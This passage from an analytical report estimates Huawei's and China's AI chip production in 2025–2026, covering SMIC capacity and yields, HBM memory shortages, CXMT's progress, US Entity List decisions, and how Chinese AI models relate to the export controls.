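or about one in seven. For the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies, it would be about one in 27. Real yields may be better than this, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. Estimating how many AI chips SMIC can supply therefore takes information from inside the industry about how many wafers it processes and how many of the dies work.

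## Estimates of Chinese AI chip output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. The higher figure is much better supported, but it includes chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies. The most detailed estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. These estimates suggest that Huawei's output has kept rising since the December 2024 rules. But half of the 2026 chips don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and together they would supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips.

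### Rival figures for 2025

The lowest estimate comes from the US government. At a House subcommittee hearing on 12 June 2025, the chairman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's recent figure of 200,000 AI chips covered Huawei or all of China. According to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000".

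That is a ceiling on what Huawei alone could make, but some accounts of the hearing confused it with a figure for all of China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) applied the figure only to Huawei. Nimitz Tech's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), a summary of the session, reported that Kessler expected China's total production to reach 200,000. Epoch AI estimates from company accounts that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 AI chips that year, so Huawei's output and China's total differ substantially.

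Most private estimates are much higher. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI puts them at 800,000. The bank Mizuho estimated more than 700,000, according to Wccftech, and the research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000. An exception comes from the German research institute MERICS, whose *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China* reports that Huawei planned to make 400,000.

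| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Foreign-made dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, for the US government | 200,000 at most | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips | Not stated |
| MERICS | 400,000 | Huawei's production plan | Not stated |
| Bernstein, cited by Epoch AI | 700,000 | Chips, half 910B and half 910C | Not stated |
| Mizuho, cited by Wccftech | Over 700,000 | Chips in the 910 series | Not stated |
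| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished chips shipped | Included |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Finished chips produced | Included |

None of these is a count of dies. The 805,000 chips consist of 653,000 910Cs, which have two logic dies each, and 152,000 910Bs, which have one:

653,000 × 2 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

Confusing dies with finished chips can nearly double an estimate. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick about the nearly three million "chips" that TSMC had made for a Huawei shell company. These were dies, and each 910C uses two, so they were enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

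The difference between production and shipments is smaller. Cambricon, which has to report both because it is a listed company, produced 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025, about 9% more than the 117,436 it sold. If Huawei's gap is even roughly similar, it can't explain why one estimate is four times another.

The two highest estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI arrived at its 2025 figure by comparing outside analysts' numbers, and it trusted SemiAnalysis most because the others gave far less detail. Bernstein and Mizuho may have done their own analysis, but neither has published enough of it to check.

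The analysts also agree more closely on the total than on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Bernstein estimates 350,000 910Cs, Patel and colleagues estimate 653,000, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The mix matters because a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B. By Epoch AI's ratings, Bernstein's mix comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch's mix of 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs comes to 530,000. Bernstein's mix would fall below Epoch's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

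### Why the official figure is so low

Shipment data published later make a total of 200,000 very hard to accept. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2025 alone, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on data from the research firm IDC. Some of those may have been made in 2024, but Huawei would have needed a very large inventory for Kessler's ceiling to be correct.

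Epoch AI suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. A strict count of this kind would be near zero, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in 2025. It is more plausible that officials counted chips with SMIC dies, regardless of where the memory came from.

Huawei could have met its shipments with very few SMIC dies. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies to make them. TSMC had supplied 2.9 million, which would have been enough for all of them, although SMIC did make some. Estimates of 800,000 for total output and 200,000 for SMIC-based output could therefore both be right.

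Officials may also have been working from an old estimate. The Financial Times put Huawei's 2024 output of 910Bs at 200,000, about half of what most other analysts estimated, and MERICS gives the same number, probably from the same source. Kessler didn't explain his method. A low figure made the controls look effective, but it could also weaken his request to Congress for the largest budget in BIS's history, and he warned members not to take "too much comfort" from it.

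### From wafers to finished chips

Analysts can also estimate output from factory capacity. They start with the number of wafers a factory begins each month, multiply by the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and multiply again by the yield. For the 910C, with its two dies and eight stacks of HBM, memory again sets a cap:

910Cs per month = min(*W* × *N* × *Y* / 2, *S* / 8)

Here *W* is wafer starts per month, *N* is dies per wafer, *Y* is the yield and *S* is the number of HBM stacks available each month.

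About 80 910C dies, each 665 square millimetres, fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer's area is about 70,700 square millimetres, 106 times that of a die, but rectangular dies leave unused space around the wafer's round edge.

Yield is the weakest input, because SMIC doesn't publish it. Mizuho estimated about 30%, according to Wccftech. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies are good. At the same density of defects, the yield for the 910C's dies would be:

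0.7^(665/137) ≈ 0.18

The table applies those two yields, and a more generous 50%, to 20,000 wafers a month. It leaves out packaging losses and the limit on memory.

| Yield | Working dies per month | 910Cs per month | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 288,000 | 144,000 | 1.7 million |
| 30% | 480,000 | 240,000 | 2.9 million |
| 50% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 4.8 million |

Patel and colleagues wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right, because 20,000 wafers would produce only 1.6 million dies even if every die worked. About 143 of the smaller Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer, but SMIC would still need a yield of 70% to reach two million a month.

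They almost certainly meant millions per year. The three yields in the table give between 3.5 million and 9.6 million dies a year. An annual figure also fits their statement that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave Ascend all its advanced capacity. At 45,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield, that capacity would produce 13 million dies a year. The error doesn't damage their main argument, but anyone who repeats the monthly figure overstates SMIC's output about twelvefold.

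The memory cap matters far more than the choice of yield. At a 30% yield, the 2.9 million 910Cs in the table would need 23 million HBM stacks a year, while China's stockpile of foreign HBM was about 13 million stacks.

The same check can be applied to an estimate at the high end of the range. In December 2025 the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Bloomberg reported that officials had relied partly on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China disputed this and doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC. The estimate is possible for dies alone, since two million 910Cs a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield. But those chips would also need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than China had ever stockpiled. Six months after giving a figure that was too low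 for Huawei's total output, the government was using one that left out the memory shortage its own rules had helped to cause.

Capacity models can also overestimate a year's output. Analysts usually quote year-end capacity, but an expanding factory starts fewer wafers over the year than that figure implies, and finished chips appear months after the wafers are started. The models can underestimate output too, because some damaged dies can still be sold.

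### SMIC's advanced capacity

Before the rules, CSIS estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at the low tens of thousands of wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 for the end of 2025, 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027, and called these numbers conservative. They also expected Huawei's own factories to add more capacity. If both sources are roughly right, SMIC's capacity may have doubled in about a year.

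That is some of the best evidence that the tool controls were too weak or too late to stop SMIC from expanding. It doesn't show whether the problem was weakness or timing, because the new lines could contain either machines that SMIC could still buy legally or ones it had stockpiled.

SMIC has also reported record revenue since the rules took effect, but this is weak evidence about its advanced chip production. Most of its business is in older generations, and it doesn't break down its revenue by process. The sums involved in AI chips are also small. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers Huawei obtained from TSMC cost roughly $500 million, and those wafers held enough dies for every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025. SMIC's total revenue was about $8 billion in 2024 alone. SMIC probably charges more per wafer than TSMC, but even if its Ascend business doubled or halved, the effect on total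 revenue would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand for older chips.

Poor yields can raise a contract chipmaker's revenue. Contract chipmakers usually charge by the wafer, so a customer whose dies mostly fail has to buy more wafers to get the same number of chips.

### Whether logic dies are still scarce

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of that year. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. At a 30% yield, making those roughly 2.5 million dies would take 8,700 wafers a month, about a fifth of SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of the year.

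If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025 on top of the 2.9 million from TSMC, and Huawei used about 2.5 million over the two years, then nearly three million dies were left over at the end of 2025, which is odd.

Later reports seem inconsistent with Huawei having three million spare dies. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described manufacturing capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design ability. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei conceded in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

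Part of the conflict may come from Huawei's switch to a new chip. Dies left over from the 910 series can't be used in the Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on its newer N+3 process, so Huawei could have had plenty of old dies but too little capacity for new ones.

Even so, the Ascend 950 shouldn't use up much of SMIC's capacity if the published estimates are right. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026, with two 400-square-millimetre dies each. If 30% of the large 910C dies work, then about 48% of these smaller ones should:

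0.3^(400/665) ≈ 0.48

143 × 0.48 ≈ 69 working dies per wafer

2.14 million / 69 ≈ 31,000 wafers a year

That is only 2,600 wafers a month. The 430,000 910Cs in the same forecast would need another 3,000 a month if all their dies came from SMIC. Packaging losses raise the total to about 7,000, or 12% of SMIC's estimated capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. Yields on N+3 are probably worse because the process is new, but even if all the yields were halved, Ascend would use less than a quarter of SMIC's capacity.

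Phone processors and other designers' AI chips also need wafers, and Patel and colleagues say SMIC has preferred phone chips because small dies are better business. But if SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month at decent yields, it's hard to see why 15 companies would be competing for the rest. The competition is a reason to suspect that SMIC's capacity or yields are lower than estimated, though it doesn't show by how much.

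The two accounts are partly compatible. Liang and Li compare manufacturing with design, not with memory. Huawei gets priority at SMIC, so memory can limit output of its best chips while smaller designers can't get wafers at all. SemiAnalysis's view that logic is no longer the constraint is convincing for the 910C in 2025, but less so for the Chinese industry as a whole in 2026, partly because half of Huawei's chips no longer use HBM. Wafers, packaging or ordinary memory limits the output of those chips instead.

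### Epoch AI's forecast for 2026

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. Its central estimate is 1.5 million chips. The last column below gives each part in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's ratings of about 0.5 for either version of the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
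| Ascend 910C | The foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM supply only about 14% of the computing power. Chips with foreign HBM supply about 43%, nearly all of it from the stockpile, and the 950PR supplies the rest.

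The number of chips produced nearly doubles from 800,000, but their total computing power grows by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The average Ascend made in 2026 is weaker than the average one made in 2025 because the 950 has much less silicon than the 910C.

The largest part of the forecast, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a production plan that Tom's Hardware reported, so it depends on Huawei meeting its own target. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This match adds only limited support, because half of Epoch's total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

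The estimate for Chinese HBM is very sensitive to timing. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of 2026, and that finishing a chip takes five months from the start of the wafer. Together these assumptions cut the estimated chip output from Chinese HBM to a quarter. Epoch also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is about a tenth as much. Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, which suggests that even 240,000 chips may be too many.

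The estimate of how much HBM is smuggled into China is mostly guesswork. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly helped move restricted HBM into the country. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in their monthly revenue as sales of smuggled memory and divides the extra revenue by an assumed price to estimate the quantity. It says readers should treat the result as a scenario. The estimate could be far too low, because other smugglers' sales would not appear in these two companies' accounts, or far too high, because some of the extra revenue may be legitimate. But only about 5% of the total, or 80,000 chips, depends on memory smuggled in 2026.

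Epoch AI also assumes that HBM supply limits production of the chips that use it. If SMIC or the packaging plants run out of capacity first, Epoch AI's figures for domestic output are upper limits.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's share of that is:

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

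At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, the computing power Huawei produces reaches 6% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has on average nearly seven times the computing power. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would produce about half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, so they can misstate how useful a chip is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of Nvidia's H20. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model for users.

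Huawei is also somewhat closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. A 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second, a 910C 3.2 and a 950DT 4, compared with 3.35 for an H100. The chips forecast for 2026 would together have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI compares bandwidth with Nvidia's total only for the chips with Chinese HBM, which come to 1.4%. The same method gives between 5% and 6% for all 1.5 million chips, so Nvidia is still ahead by a factor of almost 20. Software probably widens the gap in practice, because Nvidia's is more mature and uses more of each chip's capacity.

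The 4% figure compares two companies, so it doesn't measure China's computing power relative to America's. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, including some in China. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, as do other companies in China.

### Shipments in the first half of 2026

In the newest figures, reported by TechNode, IDC put Huawei's shipments at 572,000 AI accelerators between January and June 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and its share of the Chinese market at 28%. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44% to 678,000.

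To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, about 60% more than in the first. It seems to have managed a similarly steep rise in 2025, if it really shipped about 800,000 that year and only a little over 300,000 by June. The IDC data therefore fit Epoch AI's forecast reasonably well. They also show that Huawei shipped more in six months than SemiAnalysis had expected it to make in all of 2026 without new foreign memory.

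The published figures don't break down Huawei's shipments by Ascend model, so the chips' total computing power is uncertain. The 572,000 chips would be equal to about 290,000 H100s if all were 950PRs, and about 460,000 if all were 910Cs. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not specify which products Nvidia's figure covers, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200 and B300.

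Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Huawei's share implies a total market of about two million chips, so Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000 in six months, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Cambricon is still far from the 500,000 that Bloomberg reported as its target for 2026. Its current chip needs both SMIC wafers and HBM, so a shortage of either could limit its output.

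## What Huawei, memory makers and Chinese AI developers did after the memory ban

Since the ban took effect, Chinese officials and companies have mostly acted as if HBM were their scarcest part. Beijing indicated that it wanted the limits relaxed, and Huawei planned to use slower memory in about half of its 2026 AI chips. CXMT kept working on an advanced generation of HBM, although most of the HBM it makes fails. Chinese AI models have stayed close to the best American ones, but they are a poor test of the rules' effect because many of their developers use Nvidia chips.

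### Beijing's request in the 2025 trade talks

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted Washington to relax the HBM limits as part of a trade deal, before a possible summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington what Beijing wanted, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). Beijing worried that the limits were holding back Huawei's AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025).

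A month later, Patel and colleagues wrote that China had made the request to US officials, which would be more direct than talking to experts. It isn't clear that Chinese negotiators ever raised HBM in the talks themselves. Patel and colleagues also noted that the request left out lithography tools and access to TSMC, and took this as a sign that Beijing, too, saw memory as the bottleneck.

That is a reasonable inference, but governments also ask for what they think they can get, and Beijing may have thought it had no chance of a concession on lithography. Some of the people who spoke to the newspaper were probably trying to prevent a concession. One said that "relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC", as quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Such sources had a motive to publicise the request, but no obvious reason to misreport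 what China had asked for.

Huawei still had about half of its stockpiled memory that August, according to Epoch AI's figures. Beijing was therefore probably worried about a shortage in 2026, rather than reacting to factories that had already run out of memory.

### The two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei's product decisions are stronger evidence than the trade talks, because the company accepted lower performance. The Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with 4 terabytes per second.

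The slower version suits only part of the work of running a language model. A model first reads the user's whole prompt, a stage known as prefill, and can process thousands of tokens (small pieces of text) together, so each number that the chip fetches from memory gets used thousands of times. Then it writes its answer one token at a time, a stage known as decode, with a full read of its stored numbers for each token. If those numbers fill 67 gigabytes, the memory limits a single user's answer to:

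950PR: 1,600 / 67 ≈ 24 tokens per second

950DT: 4,000 / 67 ≈ 60 tokens per second

Serving many users at once helps, because they share each read. Both versions can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, so the 950PR can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte:

2,000 trillion / 1.6 trillion = 1,250

A byte holds two four-bit weights, and for every token the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. That makes four operations per byte for each token, so the 950PR has to process about 310 tokens for each read of the weights to keep its logic dies fully busy. The 950DT needs only 125. A prompt of a few thousand words easily supplies enough tokens. During decode, each user supplies only one token at a time, and the chip must also read a record of each user's conversation, which can't be shared between users.

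Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in phones, instead of HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, by which time CXMT should have had more HBM to sell.

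Huawei might have split the chip even with plenty of memory. Prefill can't make full use of HBM, so running it on a cheaper chip saves money. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American labs were using it for prefill.

But saving money doesn't easily explain why the cheaper version came first, accounts for so much of the year's output, and has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 also shows no sign of using slower memory this way to expand production. The 950PR therefore looks like a stopgap for a year when Huawei couldn't get enough HBM.

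Huawei's stopgap of using slower memory has probably worked better than some analysts expected. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. They were right about decode, but Huawei can run prefill on the 950PR and save its HBM for chips that need it. The memory ban therefore reduced the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number.

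### CXMT's progress with HBM

In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was making HBM2, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was skipping HBM2E to develop HBM3, which would still leave it three to four years behind the leaders.

By September CXMT had moved on to HBM3E and started "risk production", according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which relays a report in The Information. Risk production means early manufacturing runs before customers have approved the product. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory and could begin using it in commercial products in 2027. The three established makers were already mass-producing the next generation, HBM4.

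Reuters published the first yield figures on 28 October. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and an updated one meant to raise yields, and expected to begin limited production within two months. Production had begun by 7 December, according to *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026).

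Yields this low are expensive, but they don't rule out large quantities. At a 25% yield, a wafer with 580 dies of HBM2E size would supply:

580 × 0.25 / 8 ≈ 18 stacks per wafer

30,000 × 18 = 540,000 stacks per month

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers per month to HBM by the end of 2026. At the reported yield, that would produce about as many stacks as Huawei used each month in 2025. This estimate is probably too high, because HBM3E dies are likely to be larger than it assumes and the reported yield may not include losses during stacking. Still, if CXMT gave HBM that many wafers, it could supply a large part of Huawei's needs despite discarding most of its output.

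CXMT has a commercial reason to give HBM fewer wafers. Each wafer used for HBM can't be used for ordinary memory, whose price rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers. With HBM yields of 20–30%, CXMT may well make more money from ordinary memory, unless the government or customers such as Huawei cover the difference. Some of the delay in Chinese HBM may therefore have little to do with American controls.

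Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 now look too high. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese makers would produce 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips. The arithmetic works only if these are complete stacks:

7 million × 0.7 / 8 ≈ 610,000 chips

Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DT chips with Chinese memory implies just under a million stacks, at four per chip. In late November Downing reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. "In volume" is imprecise, but the report is very hard to reconcile with 7 million stacks and makes even 2 million doubtful.

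XMC has attracted much less reporting. Epoch AI says it is only beginning to increase production, and assumes in its model that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. That figure does not come from inside the company.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei had announced plans for "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, and AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT might make most of it or Huawei might make it with partners.

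Until a teardown of a 950DT shows who made the memory dies, Huawei's shipments are weak evidence that China has overcome the ban. The memory carries Huawei's brand, but the silicon may not be Chinese, and Epoch AI's forecast allows for some 950DTs with smuggled foreign HBM. The memory also may not be HBM in the usual sense, because Huawei uses custom memory in the 950PR.

### How CXMT could build HBM lines

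CXMT has built its business largely on imported machines. AI Frontiers lists stockpiled ASML immersion lithography machines and equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. CXMT also hired engineers away from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and the toolmakers taught it individual manufacturing steps, according to Patel and colleagues.

To turn ordinary memory into HBM, a maker etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with metal. It then grinds the wafer very thin, cuts out the dies and bonds them into stacks. An Epoch AI appendix on stacking logic dies, a closely related problem, lists which of the necessary tools fall under export controls.

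| Step | Some foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Lining and filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting the wafer into dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Attaching the wafer temporarily to a carrier | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | No |

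The best machines for the final bonding of HBM3, made by the South Korean company Hanmi, are restricted. Patel and colleagues don't think this matters much, because CXMT can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also preparing to make the vertical connections and stack the dies, so CXMT may not need all the tools itself, which limits what the United States could achieve by blacklisting CXMT alone.

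The controls do seem to cause some trouble. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, July 2026) reported that sanctions had blocked CXMT from getting HBM tools and that it was turning to custom memory with a three-dimensional structure. CXMT evidently didn't give up on HBM, since its HBM3E runs became public within weeks. AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then face more serious obstacles to expanding production or moving to newer generations.

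### CXMT's legal status

CXMT was still not on the Entity List in late November 2026. It is on a separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties, which the Pentagon keeps under Section 1260H of a defence law. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). (AI Frontiers wrongly describes this listing as a step BIS took in the December 2024 rules.) The list restricts the Pentagon's own dealings with the companies but doesn't stop toolmakers from selling to them.

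CXMT sued in a Washington federal court on 28 August 2026 to get off the Pentagon's list. A compliance lawyer quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify a listing. The outcome won't affect CXMT's access to chipmaking tools.

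Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments sit on the committee that decides on additions to the US Entity List. In 2025 the committee approved adding CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying to avoid new Chinese listings since late 2025, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026). China's foreign ministry responded by urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

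Both the Biden and Trump administrations bear responsibility for CXMT's continued access. The Biden administration left the company off the Entity List in December 2024, reportedly under pressure from toolmakers and Japan. The Trump administration's own committee later approved listing CXMT, but the administration chose not to do so for diplomatic reasons.

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, added to the pressure on the Commerce Department in November 2026 by urging it to deny CXMT access to American technology, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. By then BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. It ended the pause on 23 November by adding seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,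 but not CXMT, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026).

### How long the shortage may last

Chinese chip designers lost legal access to advanced HBM at the end of 2024 and will probably have to wait until at least 2027 for Chinese HBM3E in commercial products. Defenders of the rules can fairly point to this gap of two years or more. The shortage has been shorter than the gap, because the stockpile covered most of 2025 and, Epoch AI estimates, part of 2026.

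There are now many signs that the shortage is real. Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output, and some have turned to unofficial channels, where memory can cost several times more, according to Popa. In September 2026, two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, joined Huawei and Cambricon in raising prices. Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

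Critics can reply that the United States is letting CXMT use foreign machines to narrow the gap in HBM supply. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. CXMT needs a lot more equipment to expand this much, and can still order much of that equipment from abroad.

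CXMT could buy most of the tools it wanted during 2025 and most of 2026, but its yields were still poor in October 2026. This suggests that the difficulty of learning to make HBM held it back at least as much as a lack of machines. Once CXMT has learned, the number of machines it can buy will matter more, so leaving it off the Entity List will help it mostly in 2027 and later.

### Chinese AI models as a test of the rules

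Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese AI chips are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, based on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Critics might argue that the gap would be larger if the chip rules had worked.

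The small gap is weak evidence of how well the December 2024 rules worked, because they restrict what China's chip industry can buy, while Chinese AI developers get many of their chips from Nvidia. Nvidia shipped more AI chips in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026. The Trump administration has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which has much more memory bandwidth than current Chinese chips. As AI Frontiers points out, Chinese companies that buy the H200 get advanced memory inside the finished product. The HBM ban would not affect these buyers even if it stopped Huawei from building any new chips.

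Some Nvidia chips reach Chinese developers illegally. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Cotton (2025) cited an estimate that sellers had moved a billion dollars' worth of controlled chips into China within three months. He also asked for an investigation of Megaspeed, which was spun off from a Chinese state-owned cloud business. Its purchases equalled nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024, and US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Three of the seven companies that BIS blacklisted in November 2026 have Megaspeed in their names.

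Others have rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so the chips never have to enter the country. BIS did not move to restrict these rentals until November 2026.

DeepSeek's experience shows why developers prefer Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The main problem seems to have been Huawei's immature software, which the memory ban doesn't affect. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said that most of DeepSeek's tokens still came from Western hardware, and argued that its V4 model would already have been available without export controls. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, but the delay could have had many causes, and much of the hardware it lacked was Nvidia's.

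Comparing the best models' benchmark scores also misses much of what a chip shortage would do, because the scores measure only model quality. A company can concentrate its computing power on one strong model and still have too little left to serve many customers or run enough experiments.

A better test would be a leading model that a Chinese company trained and served entirely on chips with Chinese logic dies and Chinese HBM. No 2026 model can serve as that test, because Chinese HBM isn't available in volume.

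## What earlier or stricter rules would have changed

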